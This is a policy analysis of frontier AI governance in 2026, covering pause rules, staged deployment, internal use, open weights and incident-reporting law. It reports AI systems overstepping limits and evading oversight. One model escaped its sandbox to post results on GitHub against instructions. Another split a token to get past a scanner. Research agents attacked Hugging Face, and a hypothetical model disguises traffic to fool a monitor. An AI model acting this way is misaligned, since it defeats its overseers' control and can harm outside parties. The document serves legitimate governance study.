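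One of Astra's test results was encouraging. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The card also reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. A restart that depends on monitoring is therefore harder to justify for Astra than for its predecessor.

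### Whether OpenAI followed its own halt rule

Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity until the company has specified a Critical standard of safeguards. When it published the rule, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still to be done. Two weeks later the company classed Astra as Critical under the existing framework, and on September 3 it began releasing the model. No revised version with a Critical standard appears to have been public by then.

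On September 1, OpenAI published a description of the safeguards that a model like Astra requires. These must stop malicious users from getting help with serious attacks, and detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself, including during development. OpenAI listed the measures it had taken and concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

A defender of the company can argue that this satisfies the rule. The framework requires OpenAI to specify safeguards, but not to publish them or put them in a new edition. The company may also have had a more detailed internal standard.

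A standard should tell people how much protection is enough before they judge a particular model, but OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards and its conclusion that they were adequate on the same day. It reported, for example, that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, but not what score would have been too low. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that "sufficiently minimize" could describe the requirement at any level of danger. OpenAI had publicly specified safeguards for Astra, but not a Critical standard against which anyone could test them.

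It is also unclear when the duty to halt began. On a literal reading, it applies once a model reaches Critical, so OpenAI could continue some Astra training between August 7 and September 1, while it was still unsure whether Astra had reached that level. Models that the company forecasts will reach Critical need extra safeguards but not a halt. OpenAI restarted the large run only four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The timing matters a good deal if OpenAI already had most of the evidence by then, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

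The company's Safety Advisory Group can't block a decision by withholding its recommendation. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The law may add little force to the halt rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that covers legal duties, describes the Preparedness Framework as going beyond legal requirements in places. A regulator that wanted to enforce the halt rule might first have to show that the rule is part of the framework that the law makes binding.

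### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic dropped a more general pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had promised to pause training powerful models if their abilities exceeded its capacity to control them. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

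Anthropic's reason was competition. If one developer stopped to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. An unconditional pledge could also have forced Anthropic to stop indefinitely while its rivals continued, because one company probably couldn't build all the safeguards it might need.

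Critics who accept all of this can still object to the new condition. When several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so none would have to pause, even though the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest then. Anthropic also has to estimate its lead over rivals whose best models may be unreleased, and a company that wants to continue can usually find reasons to think a competitor is close behind.

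Anthropic still paused some work under the new policy. In July, it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

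In mid-August, Anthropic had also argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because a developer can suspend the riskiest environments without halting a model. But they show that "pause" can mean different things, so a law requiring one would have to state which activities must stop.

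### The argument over pausing alone

An invented example shows when a lone pause could backfire. Suppose a careful developer has a 70 percent chance of being first to build a very dangerous model, and a careless rival has a 30 percent chance. The risk of catastrophe is 1 percent if the careful developer gets there first and 3 percent if the rival does. The total risk is:

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% = 1.6%

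Suppose a pause lets the careful developer halve its own risk to 0.5 percent but raises the rival's chance of being first to 50 percent. Total risk then rises to 1.75 percent. If the rival's chance rises only to 35 percent, total risk falls to about 1.4 percent. The break-even point is 44 percent. A short pause by a developer with a comfortable lead would probably lower total risk, but a long one in a close race might raise it.

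All of this assumes that only the first developer's model matters, but the Hugging Face attack had nothing to do with who was ahead. If both companies train such models anyway, each run adds its own risk, for a total of roughly 1% + 3% = 4%. Halving the careful developer's 1% lowers the total to 3.5%, whoever finishes first. Pausing alone is much easier to justify as protection against training accidents than as protection against a careless company winning.

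OpenAI's leaders used both kinds of reasoning. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced its work on safety and alignment. Jakob Pachocki, its chief scientist, said it was urgent to prepare for the same developments outside OpenAI. The company expects other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. This is a reason for a company pausing alone to keep the pause short and use it to build defences that others can adopt.

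The events of 2026 count against the claim that competition makes voluntary pauses impossible. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training within six months of Transformer's February article on Anthropic's new policy, titled *The end of voluntary pauses*. OpenAI admitted to great cost and delays in its research, yet it still released Astra on September 3. However, these pauses were partial, lasted weeks and followed embarrassing incidents. The two companies also slowed some of their work at around the same time, so neither was entirely alone. Nobody has yet tested whether a company would stop for six months while its rivals carried on.

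A legal duty to pause would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing if it applied to every frontier developer. It would need a trigger that developers couldn't easily avoid. A halt triggered by bad test results or reported incidents would discourage testing and reporting. A duty triggered by missing evidence, such as a failure to complete the required tests or run monitors, would encourage developers to gather and report that evidence.

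### Coordinated pacing, and the case against a general slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way around the problem of acting alone. He wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, then industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, then global cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic committed unilaterally to bringing in evaluators, and that Altman agreed with the general aim and pledged to match that commitment. In a letter, AI company employees have also called for coordinated pacing.

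Both companies promised to take the one step that doesn't require anyone to slow down. Coordinating the pace of development is harder because each company would need evidence that the others had stopped, and competition law may restrict agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Outside evaluators could help provide that evidence, since they might be able to see whether a training run had stopped. If only some companies took part, they would face the same problem as a single developer that pauses, but they would have less to fear from the rest because they would account for more of the frontier.

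Some people who investigated the July attack think there is little time to arrange this. One of them, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed that the whole industry needed to slow down and pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model. His example supports leaving the decision to each developer, which knows its own models best and can stop its dangerous work without stopping other developers' work. A general slowdown would also delay useful products, including tools that help defenders find software flaws before attackers do.

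The weakness of this view is that it depends on the developer recognising the danger and acting on it. OpenAI had signs of trouble in May and continued until July. Delaying a launch also does not address theft or harmful actions during training, which need an earlier decision.

The US administration also opposes a general slowdown. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in September. The reported promises in the voluntary accord he signed that month do not include a duty to stop a training run.

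## Whether, when and how widely to deploy

After training a model, a developer has to decide who may use it and on what terms. Access usually widens in steps rather than all at once, from the developer's own staff to anyone who wants to download the weights, though some models never get past the early steps.

### What each step adds

| Step | What it adds to the risk | Whether the developer can undo it |
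|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The model can reach the developer's code, messages and computers | It can cut off access, but not reverse what the model has done |
| Selected partners | Outside networks, and partners' staff who might misuse the model or lose their passwords | Yes, by closing a few accounts |
| Hosted service with limits | Strangers, including some who try to get round the safeguards | Yes, though customers lose the service |
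| General access | Far more users and tasks, and businesses that come to depend on the model | Yes, at a high cost |
| Open weights | Users who can remove safeguards and run the model unmonitored | No |

Rare failures happen more often when more people use a model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model does something seriously harmful once in every 10 million requests. This would happen about once in 100 days if staff sent it 100,000 requests a day, but 100 times a day if the public sent it a billion. A failure that staff never saw can therefore appear within minutes of a general release.

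The risk of a deployment depends on how much damage each request can do, as well as on the number of requests. An agent with access to the developer's servers can do more damage per request than a public chatbot. Shevlane and colleagues warned that even a restricted deployment of a highly capable and badly aligned model could pose an extreme risk.

Ending access also doesn't undo the consequences. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI had a model work on a public AI-training benchmark and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, although the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This did no obvious harm,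 but OpenAI couldn't have taken back a working cyberattack either.

### Rules on when access may widen

A law could set a minimum period for testing before release, as Shevlane and colleagues suggested, but it would have to specify when the period begins. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3. A 14-day minimum starting at the model's announcement on August 7 would not have delayed the release, but one starting at its classification as Critical on September 1 would have delayed it by 12 days. Any fixed period will also be too long for some models and too short for others. A laboratory trial with novices takes months, whereas a small update to a weak model may need only a day of automated tests.

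More time for testing helps only if the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the researchers, who might have expected better behaviour under observation. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in use. Such a test can help a developer choose between two models, but it is a poor guide to how often either will misbehave after release.

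A rule can require particular safeguards at each capability level instead of a waiting period. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the measures against each, how well they work and what risk remains. Its Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower deployment. Under the framework, the group's recommendations should be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. That is sensible for a minor problem, but it also makes an outright refusal less likely.

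OpenAI now wants other companies to accept a rule of this kind. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, its chief executive and president proposed in late 2026 that companies show their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

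**Staged access** lets a developer learn from a small group before admitting a larger one. The size of each stage matters. By the same formula as for clean test runs, *N* harmless uses put the rate below about 3 ÷ *N*, with 95 percent confidence. If the next stage has *k* times as many uses, the number of harmful acts this allows is:

(3 ÷ *N*) × *kN* = 3*k*

A tenfold expansion could therefore lead to up to 30 harmful acts, and a doubling to up to 6, however many uses came before. Going from 10,000 uses to 10 million takes three tenfold steps or ten doublings. At a week per step, doubling takes seven weeks longer. This arithmetic is useful for harms that a company can notice and repair, but not for a harm that would be catastrophic the first time it happened.

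Developers can also choose early users who will reduce the danger to everyone else. SC Media described OpenAI's plan to offer the enhanced capabilities of its latest models, in tiers, only to qualifying customers who work on cyber defence. If these customers fixed 10 percent of the remaining software flaws each month, they would have fixed 27 percent after three months and 47 percent after six (1 − 0.9^6). The head start is most useful if attackers can't soon get a similar model elsewhere. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls this period a "defender's window" and expects it to be brief.

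After release, the developer has to decide which changes need a new review. OpenAI's framework covers changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model, adding significant features or publishing the weights, if the existing reports would no longer apply. It also covers small updates that turn out to make a model much more capable. Shevlane and colleagues suggested measuring the size of an update by the extra training as a share of the original training, or by the improvement on standard tests. Measuring by training could miss the most important changes, because connecting a model to new tools requires no training.

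A developer's ability to withdraw a hosted model depends mostly on preparation. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI already had systems for taking down a model on its public service but needed a new one for its research computing, which was more scattered. It was therefore better prepared to stop customers from using a model than to stop its own use. A withdrawal rule should also state what evidence triggers it and who can give the order, since a company with millions of paying users will be reluctant to act.

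### When others already offer the same capability

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause is an exception that lets it lower its safeguards when a careless rival releases a similarly dangerous model. To use it, OpenAI must meet the conditions set out earlier and share information supporting its claim that it remains more protective than the rival.

The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard prevents harm only if the attacker has no easy substitute. Suppose 100 attackers try a careful company's model and then, if it refuses, a rival's equally capable one. If the rival has no safeguards, all 100 get help whatever the first company does. The careful company's filters then only inconvenience honest users, such as biologists whose questions look suspicious.

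The argument weakens quickly if the rival has even mediocre safeguards. Suppose 100 attackers try the careful company's model first, and those who are stopped turn to the rival's model, which stops half of them. If the careful company stops 99 percent, one attacker succeeds with its model and about 50 succeed with the rival's, for a total of about 51. If it stops only 60 percent, 40 succeed with its model and 30 with the rival's, for a total of 70. Relaxing its safeguards therefore allows about 20 more attacks, even though its model is still more protective than the rival's.

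OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than its competitor is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. If two companies measured protection in the same way, only the better protected one could lower its safeguards, and it would have to stop before it reached the other's level. In practice, each company is likely to test safeguards with its own attacks. Company A's tests might show that it blocks 90 percent of attacks and company B blocks 80 percent, while B's tests show the reverse. Both could then honestly claim to be ahead and repeatedly lower their safeguards.

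Small increases in risk can also add up. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause compares safeguards with whatever rivals currently offer, so it has no fixed baseline, unlike the company's capability threshold for biology. If ten successive adjustments each raised the risk by 5 percent, which a company might not consider "meaningful", the total risk would be 63 percent higher (1.05^10 = 1.63).

Another part of the framework may have a similar effect without the public announcement. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are enough, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. A careless release by a rival could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards on a new model, even if OpenAI had not invoked the clause.

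A marginal-risk clause is most defensible if the alternative model is equally capable, easy to obtain and impossible to withdraw, as with open weights. If the alternative is a rival's hosted service, the rival could soon fix its safeguards, so any relaxation should at least be temporary. Common standards would remove much of the need for these clauses. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that such standards would let companies keep developing models without putting the more cautious companies at a disadvantage.

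### Use inside the company

Rules that apply from public release don't cover the period before it, when a model may be both powerful and poorly protected. Staff may use the model for months before customers do, often with wider permissions and sometimes before it has finished its safety training. Outsiders can't report problems with a model they don't know exists. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risk depends on how developers use and govern the models internally.

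Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, argued for separate rules in a 2025 report. It said that companies would use their best models to speed up AI research, and that the resulting models would speed it up further, largely out of public view. If one of these models were misaligned, it could gain influence over its successors or the company's computers before anyone noticed. Apollo also worried that a small group of people with exclusive access to very capable AI could acquire great power without the usual checks.

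Apollo looked at how other industries regulate dangerous work before a product reaches the market. Laboratories that handle pathogens, for example, must assess risks and restrict access long before they have a vaccine to sell. Apollo recommended that AI companies similarly evaluate models and put safeguards in place before using them internally, limit who may use a model and for what, and confidentially disclose safety-critical information to governments.

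The main objection is that internal use also lets developers find faults while only a few people are exposed to them. If staff needed a long review before each experiment, they might not discover problems until after a public release. OpenAI used this argument to defend its handling of the long-running model that had submitted its results to GitHub.

In another case, the model was trying to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it because its code contained a password-like token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so that the scanner never encountered the whole token. Each step could look harmless by itself. Incidents like these led OpenAI to pause internal access. Its new monitor can halt a session partway.

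OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low severity. Replays don't always produce the same behaviour, so this is modest evidence. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi approved of the fact that OpenAI had stopped, but warned that a company that keeps patching only the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". In his scenario, the patches remove the visible failures but leave hidden ones in place.

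OpenAI published this account on July 20 and reported no serious evasion of the new safeguards since it restored access several weeks earlier. On the same day, OpenAI staff traced the Hugging Face attack to the company's own research agents, which the safeguards for internal deployment had not stopped.

#### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026, OpenAI began to treat research as a separate stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the policy in detail. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves from one stage to the next.

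| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and some practical use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for everyday work outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers, and investigations after the event |

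OpenAI describes the move to internal deployment as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, Slack, and the company's source code and internal infrastructure. Before this step, staff test the model's alignment and how easily they can monitor it. Some tests replay records of earlier work with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Internal users get the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public. OpenAI also monitors everything its frontier models produce, watching especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

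Before external deployment, the company runs more tests, including outside tests for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from internal use. After release, it looks for patterns across accounts, since an attacker may spread suspicious requests over several.

These stages improve on a rule that starts at release, but OpenAI separates research from internal deployment mainly by how isolated the model is, rather than by what it is used for. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's research uses include a team of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Most people would call that practical use of a model. A law that covered only "internal deployment" in OpenAI's sense might not apply to either this work or the Hugging Face attack.

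#### What California and the EU require

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so internal use alone doesn't trigger the report due at release. But a large frontier developer's safety framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must also review its safeguards before using a model extensively internally, and give the state regular summaries of its assessments.

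OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* seems narrower than the statute. It covers internal use "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The statute's wording also appears to cover the risk that an employee uses an unreleased model to design a weapon, which is outside the framework's stated scope.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development. They agree to continue developing, selling or using the model only if they judge the risk acceptable, so the commitment covers more than release. Neither California nor the EU requires outside approval before internal use begins.

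### The release decisions of 2026

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to selected organisations. The company's safety framework has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so the decision did not simply follow from its published capability levels. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes forgo sales when no law requires it to. But Anthropic also chose who got access. The selected partners can repair their software early, while a small hospital or a foreign utility may have to wait and, under a voluntary rule, has no right to an explanation.

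The suspension of Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, lasted about 18 days. A developer can suspend and restore a model like this only while it keeps the weights on computers it controls. For voluntary rules, the length of a suspension matters less than who can order it. A rule is no longer voluntary if a government can order the suspension, but if only the developer can, the public depends on the developer's willingness to lose revenue. Customers need a fallback in either case, because a hospital whose records system depends on one model, for example, can't easily wait 18 days.

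OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical cyber level, after the summer's pauses in training. It withheld the strongest cyber functions from the public but offers vetted defenders more capable tools through a programme called Daybreak. The model's weights still contain the withheld abilities, so its safeguards have to detect and block each dangerous request.

At the 91.5 percent refusal rate in OpenAI's test, an attacker who made ten independent attempts to trick Astra would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). Real attackers may succeed less often, because OpenAI can notice repeated attempts and close their accounts, and a partial answer may not be enough for a serious attack. Still, the figure shows how much the public version depends on monitoring as well as refusals.

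OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests. This is the best evidence of the four for voluntary restraint, because the company gave up a finished product over its behaviour rather than its capabilities. OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for misaligned behaviour, so no published threshold clearly required the decision. Other executives could have seen the same results and released the model with a warning.

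OpenAI later published system cards for GPT-6.2. According to *How we measure alignment*, these include tests of whether agents bypass restrictions and whether models conceal obstacles from users. This suggests the cancellation prompted OpenAI to measure such failures in its next models. Outsiders would learn more if OpenAI also committed to a minimum score for release. Cancelling a public release also doesn't necessarily end internal use, and a rule that applies only once a model is released would not have covered GPT-6.1 Astra.

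### Open weights

Supporters of open weights point out that the developer of a hosted model controls what everyone else may do with it, and can raise the price, refuse a researcher access or suspend the service. With the weights, a university can study the model's inner workings without the developer's permission, and a hospital can keep patient data on its own computers. Small companies can build on the model, and people in countries that the largest developers neglect can adapt it to their languages. Open weights also spread control over AI, which would reduce the concentration of power that Apollo warned about.

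Opponents accept most of these benefits but object that releasing the weights is permanent. If researchers find a dangerous ability a year later, or somebody builds software that makes the model much more effective, the developer can't withdraw the model. Staged access offers little protection, because a single partner could leak the weights to everyone. Developers therefore have to anticipate years of improvements by other people when they test a model before release.

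Much of the disagreement depends on the type of danger. Defenders can use an open model to find and fix flaws in their own software, so wide access may help defenders as well as attackers in cybersecurity. A new pathogen is harder to defend against because vaccines take time to develop and distribute. It would be reasonable to allow open release of a model with strong cyber skills some months after defenders get it, but still withhold the weights of a model that helps novices make biological weapons.

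The two sides also disagree about what would happen without a given release. The marginal-risk argument is strongest when people can already download an equally capable model, because one more then adds little risk. It doesn't apply to the first developer to publish such a model, because that release would create the new baseline. Supporters can reply that someone else will soon publish one anyway, but even if so, a year's delay could give governments time to prepare.

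Governments could also regulate the companies that run open models for others. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes security duties for hosting companies as well as developers. These duties would affect people who rent computers to run a large model, but not a well-funded group with its own chips. A more direct measure is to leave dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, out of the training data. Users would then have to add the missing knowledge, not just remove the model's refusals, though a capable model might be able to look up or work out some of it.

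### New York's release ban

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a model's own criminal conduct.

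The ban would have applied even if a developer's own safety framework allowed the release. Legislators wouldn't have had to predict every dangerous capability or keep updating a list of tests. Courts already judge whether people took reasonable care in many other areas, such as driving and surgery.

Those courts can draw on long experience of how careful drivers and surgeons behave, but there is little comparable experience with frontier models. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will cause $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is $1 million, which looks small beside the benefits of a widely used product. If the developer instead estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model would kill 100 people, many would call the risk unreasonable. The developer would have to make this judgment first, probably using its own tests, and a court might disagree only after the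 harm had occurred. The ban could have been especially hard on developers who release open weights, because they would have to defend a decision they could never reverse.

The governor signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments removed the ban and replaced much of the original text with provisions modelled on California's. New York will instead require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company whose framework accepts high risk could therefore release a model that the first version of the bill would have prohibited.

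## What developers must document and disclose

Without its release ban, New York's law relies mainly on documents, as California's and Illinois' laws do. These documents differ in who reads them and how much the developer may leave out.

### Documents for different readers

One document isn't enough to cover what a developer must disclose. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks. The developer had already promised in its **safety framework** to monitor every use of any model that completes more than 50. In the **system card**, which the state laws call a transparency report, it tells customers and researchers the score and confirms that the monitor is on. In a **risk report**, it assesses its overall risk and admits that it monitors customers but not 200 of its own engineers.

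Two of the tasks used unrepaired software flaws, so the details go into a **confidential file** for a regulator instead of being published. If the monitor fails and the model gets into a customer's server, the developer may have to file an **incident report** with the authorities. If a manager decides to leave the failure out of that report, the public depends on a **protected disclosure** by an employee who knows about it.

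The table compares the rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission's AI Office oversees these models.

| Document | Content | Timing | Recipient | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: California, New York, Illinois | Ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, security of weights and internal use | Yearly review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days. Illinois starts in 2028 | Public | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or to comply with the law; the developer describes and justifies each |
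| Safety framework: EU Code | Risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts, who is responsible | Ready at least two weeks before release; assessed at least yearly | AI Office, within five business days | None in the AI Office's copy |
| Transparency report: all three states | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of risk assessments and their results | Before or at release | Public | As for the state frameworks |
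| Model Report: EU Code | The model's characteristics, risk assessment and safeguards | Before release | AI Office; a public summary where needed | The public summary can omit sensitive details |
| Internal-use summary: all three states | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | State agency, in confidence | None mentioned |
| Incident report: all three states | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | State agency; in Illinois also the attorney general | None mentioned; exempt from public-records requests |
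| Incident report: EU Code | What happened, the model's involvement and the response | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | Confidential under the AI Act |
| Employee disclosure: California, Illinois | A specific danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | At any time | Attorney general, federal authority or responsible colleague; in Illinois also the emergency agency | Exempt from public-records requests |

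The RAISE Act requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them, and The Paypers reports that New York has opened a portal where they must register by January 1, 2027. The act has no section on employee disclosures.

### The framework as a legal promise

The state laws require large developers to follow their safety frameworks, which companies could previously ignore with little risk beyond embarrassment. These developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

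The state laws specify the topics a framework must cover but mostly let the developer decide how to address them. A California framework must describe how the company "approaches" topics such as thresholds, outside assessment and incident response. New York requires the same topics, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks identical. But under the New York State Senate's text, the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A New York regulator could use that wording to reject a framework that would pass in California.

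The EU Code requires more. For each risk with tiers, the developer must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has already reached, and state its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also explain whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on its decision to proceed. No American state requires either. A forecast that a model will reach a new tier within six months gives a regulator time to prepare, which a system card does not, because it is published when the model is released.

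The Code also requires the developer to finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. A developer that notifies on day 0 and plans to release on day 35 must finalise the framework by day 21 to meet the two-week rule. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy by about day 28, a week before release.

Signatories must also check, at least once a year after release, whether they followed their own framework, and record any failures and the reasons for them. Serious incidents and near misses can bring this review forward, even if they involve another company's similar model. For example, after the Hugging Face attack, other signatories with similar agents might have had to review their frameworks.

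In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to address both California's law and the EU Code. Keeping this legal document separate from the Preparedness Framework makes it easier for regulators to find the information the law requires. But promises made only in the Preparedness Framework, perhaps including the halt rule, may not be binding.

### What system cards and risk reports must contain

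In California, a smaller frontier developer's transparency report on a new model need only give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. This information doesn't help anyone judge whether the model can assist with a biological weapon.

Large developers must also disclose summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can include these in a system card. But a developer could write that a model "did not reach the threshold" without giving the score, the number of attempts or the result that would have stopped the release. The Illinois General Assembly's text also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which should make models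 easier to compare.

The public may get an American transparency report only when the model is released, which is too late for outsiders to object. The EU's Model Report goes to the AI Office before release and, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), covers the processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk as well as the model's characteristics. It is closer to a safety case than to an American transparency report. But the Code requires a public version only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the regulator may learn much more than the public.

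Risk reports are useful because system cards cover only one model at a time. A company might release five models, each with a small risk of helping an attacker, while its staff use an unreleased sixth. The five system cards wouldn't show the total risk or anything about the sixth model. Anthropic commits to regular Risk Reports in its own policy, but none of the three states requires a public report on a developer's overall risk.

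The closest legal requirement is the summary of risk from internal use. California lets the developer choose a reasonable alternative to the three-month schedule, while New York's office has to agree to one. Developers can train and start using a new model within a few months, so if a company reported once a year, the state might first hear about a model after the company had replaced it.

### When an incident report is due

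| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York | It determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
| Illinois | It learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred | 72 hours |
| All three states | It discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
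| EU Code | It learns that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | The same, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | The same, for a death | 10 days |
| EU Code | The same, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also highlights the two shortest European deadlines. After the first report, the Code requires developers to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

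The event that starts the clock can matter as much as the length of the deadline. OpenAI staff noticed warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack but didn't recognise where they would lead. A company in this position could argue that it hadn't yet "discovered" an incident. That argument is weaker in New York and Illinois, where the clock starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even if nobody has drawn that conclusion.

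The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is slightly unclear. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives January 1, 2027, as the Act's effective date and lists no amendments after the Senate passed it. The bill's text delays the framework and the audits until 2028 but not incident reports, so it seems to support the 2027 date for those reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as starting all three duties in 2028.

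A developer that starts collecting evidence only after an incident may not be able to report much. According to the Code, the relevant information is often scattered and may be overwritten before anyone notices a problem, so signatories should keep records in advance. The Commission published a template for the reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the Code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but says it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

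### A break-in that injures nobody

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large developer learns that a frontier model has escaped from a hacking test. The model entered a payroll company's server and read some files. Nobody was hurt, and repairs will cost $40,000.

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

| Definition | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
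| Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or changes or steals them, causing death or injury | No. Nobody touched the weights or was hurt |
| Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Almost certainly not. The laws define catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No. It lost control, but nobody was hurt |
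| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

Whether the developer must report the incident therefore depends on how the model got out. If an engineer had misconfigured the network and the model followed an open connection, the model deceived nobody, and the developer does not have to report the incident to any state. This would be true even if the model had done the same to a hospital, as long as nobody was hurt.

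Suppose the model disguised its traffic as a software update so that the developer's monitor would ignore it. This is deception, and the exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because the test was designed to find out whether the model could attack a practice target, not whether it would fool the monitor.

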